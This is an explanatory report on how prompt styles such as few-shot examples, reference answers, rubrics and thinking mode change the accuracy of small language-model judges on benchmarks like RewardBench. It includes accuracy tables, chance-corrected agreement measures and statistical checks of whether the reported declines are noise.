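# How prompt style changes the verdicts of small language-model judges, and when few-shot examples hurt them

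## What is a small language-model judge, and what goes into its prompt?

A language-model judge is a language model that evaluates text, most often responses from other language models. The judge receives a prompt containing a user's request and one or more responses, and returns a verdict, which can be a score, a choice between two responses, or a yes or no. Researchers call this practice LLM-as-a-judge and use it to compare models on benchmarks, filter training data, and supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where an algorithm adjusts a model to make its high-scoring responses more likely.

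The verdict depends on both the judging model and what else the prompt contains. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) changed only the prompt of three small Qwen 3 models. Accuracy moved by more than ten points in some categories, and worked examples raised it more often than they lowered it.

There is no agreed size limit for a small language model. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) includes models with up to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The largest model that Jayarao and colleagues tested has 4 billion, and some judges have fewer than half a billion.

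### Why anyone uses a small judge

The most obvious reason to use a small judge is price. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured a cost of about $12 per 1,000 judgments for GPT-6, a frontier model, at a low reasoning setting. That is affordable for a single benchmark run, but reinforcement learning requires many more judgments because the judge has to score every response the model in training produces, often several times. The science questions in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) have about 7.5 criteria each. With one call per criterion, judging 100,000 responses would take about 750,000 calls and cost roughly $9,000 at GPT-6's rate. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of judges for computer-operating agents, puts the number of calls in a training run in the millions and concludes that frontier judges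 are too expensive for that use.

Small judges also save computing time. *DecomposeRL* (2026) replaced a 32-billion-parameter judge with eight specially trained judges of 400 million parameters each. The training run shrank from 240 to 48 GPU-hours, plus a one-time 24 hours to train the judges, and the resulting model lost half a point of accuracy on familiar data and about a point on other data. In *Our Own Jev* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter judge had a median latency of 176 milliseconds per session, against 1.77 seconds for a frontier judge, but these figures are not directly comparable because the first was measured on the server and the second covers the whole round trip. Measured from the client, 1,000 sessions took 18 minutes with the small judge and about half an hour with the frontier judge.

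A small model also gives the user more control. Laddha and colleagues point out that it runs on one GPU that the user owns, whereas a hosted judge takes the data outside the local network and its provider can change the model without notice. For medical or psychological conversations, this control can matter more than the fee. *aipsy-judge* (2026) stresses that its judge keeps every transcript on the user's machine, so nobody has to remove names first and risk missing some. That model has 26 billion parameters and is small only in the compute it uses, since about 4 billion are active for each token.

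### Prompted judges and scalar reward models

A reward model is any model whose score trains another model or selects among its outputs. A prompted judge can fill that role. More often, though, the term refers to a scalar reward model, which works differently. As Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe it, developers take a language model, fit it with a final layer that outputs one number, and train it on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. If the two responses receive the numbers r1 and r2, the model's probability that people prefer the first is

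exp(r1) / (exp(r1) + exp(r2)).

The predicted probability that one response is better than another depends only on the difference between their scores, and a lead of 1 gives a probability of about 73%. The model's input is a request and a response, with no instructions on how to judge. The two reward models that Li and colleagues tested also use no rubric, though one of them compares responses directly instead of scoring each alone. The training data have already determined what "better" means, so prompt style is hardly an issue for these models.

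Two less familiar kinds of judge also take a prompt, but they differ from the ordinary kind in their readout, the way one extracts the verdict. Decision models, which several companies released in the autumn of 2026, take written instructions and a list of allowed answers and return a probability for each answer without writing any text. Xie and colleagues use a simple trained classifier to read verdicts from a small model's internal activations.

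Judges also differ in how many responses they evaluate at a time. A pointwise judge scores one response, a pairwise judge chooses between two, and a listwise judge ranks several or picks the best of them. Pairwise judging suits questions of taste, where an absolute score means little, but as Xie and colleagues note, a single preference doesn't show which parts of a response were wrong. Pointwise scoring can produce ties. When Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) asked generative models to rate responses from 1 to 10 in *RewardBench 2*, the models often gave several responses the same rating, so the scorers had to award half a point for a two-way tie at the top.

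### One case, five ways to judge it

For example, a judge might compare two responses to the request "A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:15. How long is the trip?" Response A is "1 hour 35 minutes." Response B is "Great question! Counting from 9:40 to 11:15, the trip takes 1 hour and 45 minutes in total. Enjoy the ride!" Only Response A is correct, but a weak judge may well pick Response B because it is longer and friendlier.

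The baseline prompt contains a request, two responses to it, and an instruction to choose the better response. Markers show where each response begins and ends. The judge has to work out for itself how the responses differ. The other prompt styles start from this text.

| Style | What it adds for the train case |
|---|---|
| Baseline prompt | Nothing |
| Few-shot examples (here 1-shot) | Before the case, a solved one: the request "What is 15% of 80?", the responses "15" and "12", and the verdict "B" |
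| Reference answer | Between the request and the responses: "Reference answer: 1 hour 35 minutes" |
| Rubric | After the responses: "Check that the duration is correct. Penalise confident errors. Ignore length, tone and order." |
| Repeated judging | No text; the same prompt runs several times and the majority verdict stands |

The placement of the examples follows the templates of Jayarao and colleagues, who used three, five or seven. The examples contain nothing about trains, but they can show the judge the expected output format and, less precisely, what sort of response should win. Each example also includes its own request and two responses, so using seven multiplied the computation per verdict by seven to ten.

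A reference answer changes the task more, because the judge can compare two durations instead of calculating one. Jayarao and colleagues took their reference answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model than the judges. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) had GPT-5.6 write one for each request. Laddha and colleagues put the benchmark's answer key into the prompt for every correctness verdict. Accuracy figures from these set-ups therefore reflect both the judge and the source of its reference answers.

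Rubrics vary the most. Jayarao and colleagues wrote one for each subset of their benchmark. Each lists checks to make and faults to penalise, and ends with an instruction to ignore the order and names of the responses. Their printed rubric template also repeats the user's question. This may be a misprint, but if it isn't, the rubric condition differs from the baseline in both the rubric and the repeated question. Xie and colleagues instead give their judge one criterion per call and have it decide whether the response meets that criterion. Fixed weights combine these decisions into a single reward.

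Jayarao and colleagues call repeated judging "n-best", which is easily confused with best-of-n selection. In repeated judging, the judge evaluates the same responses several times, and the verdicts are combined to get a steadier result. Three runs on the train case might return A, B and A, giving a combined verdict of A. Best-of-n selection uses the judge to improve another model's output. That model writes, say, 16 answers to the train question, the judge scores each one, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. Malik and colleagues write this as taking the largest of the rewards r1 to rN. A developer can combine the two procedures, but getting three verdicts on each of 16 answers takes 48 calls.

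### The two benchmarks

Measuring a judge's accuracy requires cases with a known correct verdict. RewardBench, built by Lambert and colleagues, has 2,985 such cases in its four main categories. Each case contains a request, a chosen response and a rejected response.

- Chat (358 pairs) sets clearly stronger answers to open-ended requests against weaker ones.
- Chat Hard (456) contains trick questions and rejected responses that look good but answer a slightly different request.
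- Safety (740) tests whether the judge favours refusals of dangerous requests, and also whether it favours real answers to harmless requests that merely sound dangerous.
- Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct mathematics or program code with faulty versions.

A judge that guesses at random gets 50% of pairs right on average. On the 740 Safety pairs, a judge that always picked the refusal would get about 66% right, because the preferred response is a refusal in 490 of them. This assumes that each pair sets a refusal against an answer.

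RewardBench 2 is harder than the original RewardBench, and models score about 20 points lower on it. Malik and colleagues collected 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following (such as "Answer without the letter u"), mathematics, safety, focus, and ties. In the first five, one response in four is correct, so the chance level is 25%, compared with 50% on RewardBench. Part of the drop in scores comes from this lower chance level. An accuracy of 60% covers a fifth of the distance from chance to a perfect score on RewardBench, and nearly half of it in these five domains. The ties domain covers requests with many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model earns credit in this domain for scoring all the right answers above all the wrong ones, and for keeping the gap between right and wrong wider than the spread among the right ones.

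### Accuracy over both orders

Pairwise judges often prefer the response in one position, either first or second. Jayarao and colleagues therefore presented every pair twice, with the responses swapped the second time, and counted both verdicts.

Let C be the position consistency, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same response in both orders, and let a be its accuracy on those pairs. On a consistent pair the two verdicts are both right or both wrong, so these pairs contribute C × a to the total. On any other pair the judge picks the same position twice. The correct response occupies that position in exactly one of the two orders, so one verdict is right and one is wrong, and these pairs contribute (1 − C) / 2. Together:

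both-order accuracy = C × a + (1 − C) / 2.

A judge with C = 0.8 and a = 0.75 scores 0.6 + 0.1, or 70%. A judge that always picks the first response has C = 0 and scores exactly 50%, whatever the responses contain. That score looks like random guessing, although the judge may be deterministic. Accuracy cannot exceed (1 + C) / 2, which is the score when a = 1.

That ceiling can be low. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) tested judges on summaries and action items from business calls. OpenAI's decision model GPT-6-Luna-Decisions picked the same response in both orders for only 48.9% of pairs, and picked whichever response was shown first both times for 45.6%. These judges could also declare a tie, so the formula doesn't apply exactly, but an equally consistent judge that could not declare ties would have a ceiling of 74%.

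The derivation assumes that every output is a valid verdict, but very small models sometimes produce invalid ones. With a rubric in the prompt, the 0.6-billion-parameter model in Jayarao and colleagues' study didn't give its verdict in the required format on 16% of the Reasoning cases. If such outputs count as errors, the accuracy of a judge that otherwise always picks the first response drops from 50% to 42%.

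Subramanian also swaps the responses for another purpose, averaging the judge's probabilities over the two orders and drawing one verdict from the average. Suppose the judge gives the correct response a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. Counting the orders separately gives one correct verdict and one wrong one, while the average, 0.65, gives a single correct verdict, so the two kinds of accuracy are not interchangeable.

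### Agreement beyond chance

Many tests compare a judge with human raters or with a stronger model, and raw agreement can then flatter it. Suppose a human accepts 80 of 100 responses and a judge accepts 90. They both accept 76 and both reject 6, so they agree on 82%. But two raters with these acceptance rates would agree often even if they decided independently: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the judge fills:

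kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.31.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and negative values mean less than expected by chance. A judge that accepted everything would agree with this human 80% of the time and have a kappa of zero. Scott's pi, a similar measure, computes chance agreement from the two raters' pooled acceptance rate and is 0.29 here.

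On the business calls, Laskar and colleagues used kappa to measure how well models' pairwise verdicts agreed with those of GPT-6.1-Sol, a stronger model. Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 0.64. The five prompted models with 9 billion parameters or fewer, given no examples, all scored between −0.06 and 0.05. GPT-6.1-Sol's verdicts can be wrong, but the small judges agreed with them only about as often as expected by chance.

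## How far do scores move when only the prompt changes?

Jayarao and colleagues tested Qwen 3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on all four RewardBench categories. Each model judged in all five ways described above, and in a further setting with thinking mode on. Thinking mode doesn't change the prompt text, so its effect comes from how the model answers rather than from its instructions.

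The judges ran at a temperature of 0.7, or 0.6 in thinking mode. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each word, and at 0.7 the same prompt can produce different verdicts on different runs.

The table gives both-order accuracy in percent. The average weights the four categories equally. Compute is the amount of arithmetic used, given as an average multiple of the baseline's. B stands for billion parameters.

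| Model | Setting | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Baseline | 63.97 | 44.52 | 47.77 | 51.53 | 51.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.6B | 3-shot | 63.69 | 47.04 | 55.68 | 50.98 | 54.3 | 4.0 |
| 0.6B | 5-shot | 65.92 | 48.85 | 56.89 | 49.51 | 55.3 | 6.4 |
| 0.6B | 7-shot | 68.16 | 48.36 | 57.97 | 50.96 | 56.4 | 9.1 |
| 0.6B | Reference | 57.12 | 45.83 | 49.66 | 50.11 | 50.7 | 1.5 |
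| 0.6B | Rubric | 70.95 | 44.74 | 43.99 | 51.73 | 52.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.6B | Repeated | 68.44 | 46.05 | 48.38 | 52.14 | 53.8 | 3.0 |
| 0.6B | Thinking | 83.03 | 46.60 | 48.11 | 70.32 | 62.0 | 2.2 |
| 1.7B | Baseline | 86.45 | 46.60 | 71.59 | 65.79 | 67.6 | 1.0 |
| 1.7B | 3-shot | 86.94 | 51.04 | 78.38 | 65.11 | 70.4 | 3.7 |
| 1.7B | 5-shot | 87.43 | 51.86 | 79.39 | 65.82 | 71.1 | 5.8 |
| 1.7B | 7-shot | 89.25 | 52.08 | 79.80 | 66.09 | 71.8 | 8.1 |
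| 1.7B | Reference | 91.55 | 49.56 | 67.91 | 74.41 | 70.9 | 1.4 |
| 1.7B | Rubric | 87.29 | 49.67 | 84.46 | 63.41 | 71.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.7B | Repeated | 88.55 | 45.61 | 72.50 | 65.68 | 68.1 | 3.0 |
| 1.7B | Thinking | 93.02 | 60.14 | 71.69 | 86.92 | 77.9 | 1.8 |
| 4B | Baseline | 95.11 | 60.09 | 84.19 | 77.06 | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| 4B | 3-shot | 92.04 | 65.46 | 90.61 | 80.70 | 82.2 | 3.7 |
| 4B | 5-shot | 93.30 | 68.86 | 91.35 | 79.73 | 83.3 | 5.8 |
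| 4B | 7-shot | 94.27 | 69.41 | 91.69 | 79.15 | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| 4B | Reference | 95.11 | 70.34 | 90.00 | 85.65 | 85.3 | 1.4 |
| 4B | Rubric | 93.16 | 68.86 | 95.34 | 78.52 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| 4B | Repeated | 96.09 | 61.73 | 84.46 | 77.77 | 80.0 | 3.0 |
| 4B | Thinking | 96.09 | 78.78 | 87.70 | 96.08 | 89.7 | 1.8 |

On average, a larger model helped more than any prompt. Going from 0.6B to 1.7B added 15.7 points to the baseline, and going from 1.7B to 4B added another 11.5. Seven examples added 4.2 to 4.5 points at each size. Thinking mode added a little over 10 points at each size. With thinking, the 1.7B judge scored 77.9%, close to the 4B judge's 79.1% without it.

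Reference answers and rubrics helped the larger judges more. Adding a reference answer lowered the 0.6B judge's average by 1.3 points and raised the other two averages by 3.3 and 6.2 points. Adding a rubric raised the three averages by 0.9, 3.6 and 4.9 points, in the same order. Repeated judging added less than two points at any size.

### The same addition can help one judge and hurt another

These averages combine gains and losses. With a reference answer, the 4B judge's accuracy on Reasoning rose from 77.06% to 85.65%, while the 0.6B judge's accuracy on Chat fell from 63.97% to 57.12%. At 1.7B, the reference raised accuracy by 8.6 points on Reasoning but lowered it by 3.7 on Safety, so model size alone doesn't explain the difference. The reference raised accuracy in eight of the twelve combinations of model and category, lowered it in three, and didn't change it for the 4B judge on Chat.

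The rubric produced the largest gain of any added text, raising the 1.7B judge's Safety score from 71.59% to 84.46%, but the 0.6B judge's score on the same category fell from 47.77% to 43.99%. Because each subset has its own rubric, the Safety rubrics can reveal whether refusing is correct. The rubric for dangerous requests defines refusal as the right behaviour, while the one for harmless requests that sound dangerous penalises unnecessary refusals. Telling these two kinds of request apart is a good part of what the category tests. In ordinary use, someone would have to sort the requests before applying the rubrics, so the 95.34% that the 4B judge reached with a rubric is probably too optimistic.

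Few-shot examples raised accuracy in 28 of 36 cells (three models, four categories, three numbers of examples). The average change was a gain of 3.6 points. All 18 cells for Chat Hard and Safety went up, by as much as 10.2 points for the 0.6B judge on Safety. The eight declines all fall in Chat and Reasoning:

- 0.6B Chat at three examples, and 0.6B Reasoning at three, five and seven
- 1.7B Reasoning at three examples
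- 4B Chat at three, five and seven

Most of the declines are tiny. The 0.6B model's score on Chat fell from 63.97% to 63.69%, a difference of two verdicts out of 716. The largest decline was the 4B model's on Chat, from 95.11% to 92.04% with three examples. That loss shrank to 1.8 points with five examples and 0.8 with seven. On Reasoning, the 4B model's gain also shrank, from 3.6 points with three examples to 2.1 with seven.

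A score can also rise because format errors disappear, even if the judge's choices get worse. On Chat, 6.7% of the 0.6B judge's baseline outputs had a format error, and none did with five examples. The baseline score of 63.97% corresponds to 458 of all 716 verdicts, which suggests that badly formatted outputs counted as errors. If so, the judge was right on about 69% of its valid verdicts at baseline and 66% with five examples, so its choices may have become slightly worse.

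### Is the Chat decline more than noise?

The decline on 4B Chat is the strongest evidence in this experiment that examples can hurt accuracy. Jayarao and colleagues give no error bars, but the published percentages allow a rough test. Chat's 358 pairs give 716 verdicts. Accuracy fell from 95.11% (681 correct) to 92.04% (659 correct), so errors rose from 35 to 57.

Suppose that all 716 verdicts are independent. The standard error of the difference between two accuracies p1 and p2 is then

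√(2 × p × (1 − p) / n),

where p is the pooled accuracy, here 93.6%, and n is 716. This gives 1.3 points. The observed difference is 3.07 points, so z, the difference divided by its standard error, is about 2.4. By the usual convention, a z above 1.96 is unlikely to be luck.

But the two verdicts on a pair are not independent, because they concern the same two responses, and a judge that gets one order wrong will often get the other wrong too. If only the pairs are independent, n is 358, the standard error grows to 1.8 points, and z falls to about 1.7.

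The true value probably lies between these two. The 4B judge's position consistency on Chat was 95.25%, or 341 of 358 pairs. It made one error in each of the other 17 pairs, so the remaining 18 errors must come from nine pairs that it got wrong in both orders. If the errors with three examples cluster in the same way, z is about 1.9.

All three calculations treat the two prompts as if they had judged different pairs, although both judged the same ones. A paired test would use only the pairs where the number of errors changed. Its result depends on how much the two sets of errors overlap, and working that out would require the individual verdicts, not just the totals. If all 35 old errors remained and the examples added 22 new ones, each on a different pair, z would be about 4.7. If the examples corrected every old error and produced 57 new ones, mostly two to a pair, z would be about 1.6.

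This decline is also the worst of 36 results, and even if examples had no effect, one or two of 36 comparisons would be expected to pass 1.96 by chance. However, the decline doesn't seem to come from an unusually lucky baseline run, because repeated judging with the same baseline prompt scored even higher on Chat, at 96.09%.

The few-shot decline may well be real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the gains. On 4B Safety, seven examples raised the number of correct verdicts from 1,246 to 1,357 out of 1,480, which gives a z of 6.3 if all verdicts are independent and 4.4 if only pairs are independent. For the 4B gain on Chat Hard, the values are 4.2 and 2.9. The drop in 0.6B Chat with the reference is about as uncertain as the few-shot decline, at 2.6 and 1.9. The drop in 0.6B Safety with the rubric is more uncertain, at 2.1 and 1.5.

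The same arithmetic works less well for Reasoning. Several of its percentages don't correspond to a whole number of verdicts out of 2,862, so the category score may be a weighted average of its subsets.

### Unstable verdicts on Chat Hard

The both-order formula shows what lies behind the 4B judge's 60.09% on Chat Hard. Its position consistency there was 72.81%. Solving the formula for a, the accuracy on consistent pairs, gives

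a = (0.6009 − 0.2719 / 2) / 0.7281 ≈ 0.64.

The judge chose the right response in both orders on about 46% of the pairs and the wrong one in both orders on 26%, and its choice changed with the order on the remaining 27%. Even if it had been right on every consistent pair, its overall accuracy would have been 86%. With thinking mode, consistency rose to 80.04% and accuracy on the consistent pairs rose to about 86%. The share of pairs wrong in both orders fell to about 11%, so thinking did more than reduce the judge's dependence on order.

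Jayarao and colleagues report drawing 1,000 items from RewardBench for their bias tests. If so, the consistency and accuracy figures cover different sets of pairs. However, the consistency figure for Chat Hard, 72.81%, matches 332 of 456 pairs, which is the full category, and the figures for Chat and Safety also fit their full categories, so the position test may have covered all of RewardBench.

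The other bias tests added a sentence that should not affect the verdict, either that 90% of people preferred a particular response or that one of the assistants volunteers at an animal shelter. Without thinking, the 4B judge kept its verdict in 86.6% of cases after the first and 89.2% after the second, averaged over the four categories. With thinking, it kept 91.8% and 93.8%. Lengthening the rejected response had a bigger effect. When another model padded it with redundant sentences, the judge kept 73.9% of its verdicts without thinking and 83.5% with thinking.

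Not all of these changes can be attributed to the added text. At a temperature of 0.7, some verdicts would have changed if the judge had run again on the same prompt, and no control measured how many. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of the prompt from this random variation by repeating every combination of wording and order several times. Its main judges are larger, at 27 to 31 billion parameters. Two identical calls to Qwen3.6-27B at a temperature of 1 disagreed about 35% of the time. In a control where all the supposedly different prompts were identical, a conventional measure with two calls per prompt still showed an effect of wording, while the corrected measure put it near zero.

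Lowering the temperature to 0 made repeated calls to Qwen agree almost always, but the effect of wording rose nearly fivefold. Feng and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which lower temperatures amplify small differences between prompts. Suppose one wording gives response A a 55% chance at a temperature of 1 and another gives it 45%. At 0.2 these chances become about 73% and 27%, and at 0 the first wording always yields A and the second always yields B.

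Random calls affect these counts of changed verdicts more than they affect the accuracy table, where chance errors largely cancel over hundreds of pairs. They still add noise to small differences such as the one on Chat.

### Where thinking changes the result

Jayarao and colleagues report how often thinking mode was right where the baseline was wrong, and the reverse, at 4B. On Chat Hard, only thinking was right in 22.53% of cases, and only the baseline in 3.96%. The figures were 16.58% and 1.72% on Reasoning, and 6.15% and 2.70% on Safety. On these three sets, thinking corrected many more verdicts than it spoiled. On Chat the figures were 2.66% and 1.82%, or about 19 verdicts against 13, a difference that could easily be chance.

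The pattern was similar outside English. On a fifth of M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, thinking raised the 4B judge's average from 75.57% to 84.45%. Its score rose 20 points in the Reasoning category but did not improve in Chat.

The cost looks modest by the measure in the table, which estimates the number of arithmetic operations. For a model with N layers of width d, reading a prompt of L tokens takes

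N × [(4 + 2r) × L × d² + 2 × d × L²]

operations, where r describes how much each layer widens internally. For short prompts the first term dominates and the cost is roughly proportional to length, which is why few-shot examples are so expensive. Thinking adds only output, and on 4B Chat about 84% of the baseline's arithmetic went into reading the prompt.

The amount of computation doesn't predict waiting time well, however, because a model reads its prompt in parallel but writes its output one token at a time. Subramanian ran a newer 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B, on a laptop GPU with thinking switched on. The median judgment took 117 seconds and 3,319 tokens of reasoning. A decision model of the same size, which writes nothing, took 0.7 seconds.

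The other multiples need adjusting too. The 1.4 to 1.5 for reference answers leaves out the compute Claude 3.5 Sonnet used to write them. The figure for few-shot examples may be too high, since a server can store its work on the examples and reuse it when every case uses the same ones. The absolute estimates are also unreliable. They assign all three models the same amount of input computation, 4.52 trillion operations for a baseline Chat case, although a larger model needs more arithmetic per token. This error affects the ratios within one model less, because they depend mainly on the number of tokens.

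### Conclusions that go beyond the table

Some of Jayarao and colleagues' conclusions don't match their results. They write that rubrics beat thinking on Safety across model sizes, which holds at 1.7B and 4B, but at 0.6B the rubric gave the lowest Safety score of all eight settings. They also describe Chat Hard as the category where thinking consistently makes the biggest difference, but thinking raised Reasoning scores more over the baseline at every size. At 0.6B, thinking added only 2.1 points on Chat Hard, less than few-shot examples did.

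With seven examples, the smallest judge scored 58% on Safety, contrary to the claim that it cannot pass 50% on Chat Hard and Safety. The claim holds for Chat Hard, where the judge never reached 50%. The overhead of thinking was 4.28 times the baseline for the 0.6B judge on Reasoning, whereas the abstract's figure is under twice.

The experiment covers only one model family, one writer of reference answers and one set of rubrics. Jayarao and colleagues don't state where the few-shot examples came from or how they chose them. The few-shot rows therefore can't separate the effect of having examples from the effect of these particular ones.

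### Newer small judges

Work from 2026 repeats parts of the experiment with newer models, and the smallest judges are still weak. *JudgeProfile* (2026) tested 21 judges on 11,765 pairs, and Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 47.9%, compared with 63.8% for the 4B version and 66.7% for the 9B. When asked which response had more of a given attribute, the 0.8B and 2B versions chose the response shown second about 80% of the time. A judge with that bias can be consistent on at most 40% of pairs, because choosing the same response in both orders means choosing each position once. Its both-order accuracy therefore cannot exceed 70%.

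Few-shot examples again brought modest gains in *Noise-Response Calibration* (2026). Twenty examples raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 41.2% to 44.3% and GPT-5-nano's from 48.7% to 51.5%. OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models, so they may not count as small by this report's limits. The larger GPT-4o gained 4 points, so the examples did not help weak models in particular.

The closest replication of the reference result is *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which had judges compare 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks in both orders. A reference answer raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 75.7% to 82.3% and Qwen3-14B's from 77.8% to 86.1%, gains well beyond sampling noise. The effect again varied by category, and the 8B judge lost 1.6 points on legal writing. Having Qwen3-14B write its own rubric before judging raised its accuracy by only 0.4 points. The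 RewardBench rubrics, by contrast, were written by hand, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the model's own rubrics were too generic to capture the legal issues.

The evidence on thinking is mixed. Subramanian found large gains for Qwen3.5-4B:

| Benchmark | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench (pairs with a checkable correct answer) | 65.6% | 84.0% |
| LLMBar (instruction following) | 67.3% | 84.7% |
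| RewardBench 2 (best of four) | 72.3% | 85.0% |

The thinking runs used only one order, and a 4,000-token limit cut off the reasoning in 63% of the JudgeBench cases, forcing the model to give a verdict at that point. On the legal pairs, thinking raised Qwen3-4B's score by 1.7 points and lowered Qwen3-8B's by 0.9. With 2,662 verdicts per setting, the standard error of such a difference is at least 1.2 points, so neither result is clearly different from zero. Qwen3-4B gained more than 10 points from thinking on RewardBench, so the size of the gain depends heavily on what the judge has to evaluate.

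Prompts may change how larger judges behave while barely affecting their accuracy. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models check answers to 600 difficult questions, with the correct answers supplied. They compared a minimal prompt with one that had four examples and a longer one with detailed instructions. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and rarely changed with the design. Leniency, which they define as the share of a judge's errors that consist of accepting a wrong answer, fell by 28.9 points with detailed prompts. An average judge made only about 21 errors, so this drop corresponds to roughly six verdicts. Accuracy also had little room to change, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the correct label for 553 of the 600 questions from the judges themselves, after at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning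 effort had agreed on it.

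## When do few-shot examples lower a judge's accuracy, and when do they raise it?

In the Qwen 3 experiment, examples raised accuracy in 28 of 36 comparisons, and all eight declines were in two categories. Other studies have found both gains and losses. The idea that examples hurt weak judges in particular comes from a 2024 study that changed several parts of the prompt at once.

### An early warning about longer prompts

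*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on a deliberately easy task. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions from TriviaQA. Eleven language models and two simple text-matching rules then marked each answer "correct" or "incorrect". The language models had the accepted answers in their prompts. Human markers agreed with their own majority verdict at a Scott's pi of 0.96. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B reached 0.87 or 0.88 against a human marker, while the judges with 8 billion parameters or fewer ranged from 0.26 to 0.77.

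The judges used four prompts. Two short ones of about 45 and 58 tokens only asked for a verdict, one of 245 tokens added guidelines, and one of 301 tokens included both guidelines and examples. As the prompts got longer, the three strongest judges agreed slightly more with humans and the others agreed less. Thakur and colleagues suggest that weaker judges can't follow many instructions at once. Model size doesn't fully explain the difference, since Llama-2 70B, with a Scott's pi of 0.69, was not among the three that improved.

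This is weak evidence about few-shot examples. The examples in the longest prompt are short illustrations inside the rules, such as marking "December" wrong when the answer is "December 20", rather than judged cases. That prompt also replaces the four earlier guidelines with three different ones, and it lets an unsure judge answer "maybe correct" even though it requires a single word, "correct" or "incorrect". Comparing the 245-token and 301-token prompts therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the examples.

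The step that adds guidelines is cleaner, but one guideline calls for a verdict of True or False, while the closing instruction calls for "correct" or "incorrect". A weak judge could lose agreement just by choosing the wrong pair of words. The size of the change at each step is also uncertain, because the scores for each prompt appear only in a graph.

Longer prompts don't always help strong judges. The ten reasoning models that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested made 406 errors in about 12,000 verdicts with the minimal prompt and 386 with four examples, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the long, detailed prompt they made 475. Most of the increase came from questions on which the judges were nearly unanimous, where errors rose from 47 to 159. In only 12.6% of those 159 errors did the judges accept a wrong answer, so the long prompt had made them too strict.

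### Twelve tasks, six small judges

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner comparison in *ALTRA-TEST*, a study of when a language model can replace a human annotator. They ran six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and five commercial models on twelve text datasets, first with no examples and then with five.

For each item, the test draws three human labels and replaces one with the judge's label. It then measures the resulting panel's agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but also works for more than two raters and for ordered scales. The judge passes if the test shows, at the 5% significance level, that the swap lowers alpha by less than a tenth of the human disagreement. On SummEval, where people rated the quality of summaries, three humans reach an alpha of 0.60, so their disagreement is 0.40 and the swap must lower alpha by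 less than 0.04. Only two of the three pairs of raters in a panel include the judge, so a change in the judge's agreement with humans produces a somewhat smaller change in the panel's alpha.

The table shows what five examples did to the mixed panel's agreement. The counts are numbers of judges and leave out ties.

| Dataset | Task | Humans only | Small judges up / down | Mean change | Commercial judges up / down | Mean change |
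|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Loneliness labels | 0.90 | 6 / 0 | +0.13 | 5 / 0 | +0.17 |
| Measuring-Hate-Speech | Hate speech | 0.53 | 6 / 0 | +0.11 | 2 / 1 | 0.00 |
| ConvAbuse | Abuse in conversations | 0.72 | 5 / 1 | +0.09 | 3 / 2 | 0.00 |
| EPIC | Irony | 0.20 | 5 / 1 | +0.02 | 3 / 1 | +0.01 |
| Scruples | Moral judgment | 0.38 | 5 / 1 | +0.02 | 0 / 5 | −0.02 |
| ChaosNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.28 | 5 / 0 | +0.02 | 1 / 3 | −0.01 |
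| DICES-350 | Safety of chatbot replies | 0.20 | 4 / 1 | +0.01 | 5 / 0 | +0.04 |
| Persuasion | Persuasiveness | 0.31 | 3 / 1 | +0.01 | 4 / 1 | +0.06 |
| CEBaB | Restaurant reviews | 0.72 | 1 / 3 | 0.00 | 3 / 1 | +0.02 |
| MultiPref | Choice between two responses | 0.28 | 2 / 4 | −0.01 | 0 / 4 | −0.03 |
| SummEval | Quality of summaries | 0.60 | 2 / 3 | −0.03 | 0 / 5 | −0.03 |
| 10k-Prompts | Quality of user prompts | 0.37 | 1 / 4 | −0.06 | 2 / 2 | +0.01 |

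Few-shot examples raised agreement for the small judges in 45 of 72 cases and lowered it in 19. For the commercial judges, they raised it in 28 of 60 cases and lowered it in 25. If anything, the small judges gained more often, which is the opposite of what the TriviaQA result would suggest.

Examples helped the small judges most where they had started far below the humans. On hate speech, their panels averaged 0.30 without examples and 0.41 with five. The commercial judges' panels scored 0.47 without examples and gained nothing from them, so five examples closed more than half of the gap between the two groups. The examples probably showed the small judges how the annotators used the labels.

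The tasks closest to ordinary judging gave mixed results. On the safety of chatbot replies, nine of the eleven judges improved, which fits the Safety gains in the Qwen 3 experiment. On MultiPref and SummEval, 16 of 22 results fell and four rose. Some SummEval results fell sharply, from 0.50 to 0.38 for the panel with Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.33 to 0.20 for the one with Llama-3.2-3B, but the panel with Qwen3-14B rose from 0.43 to 0.56.

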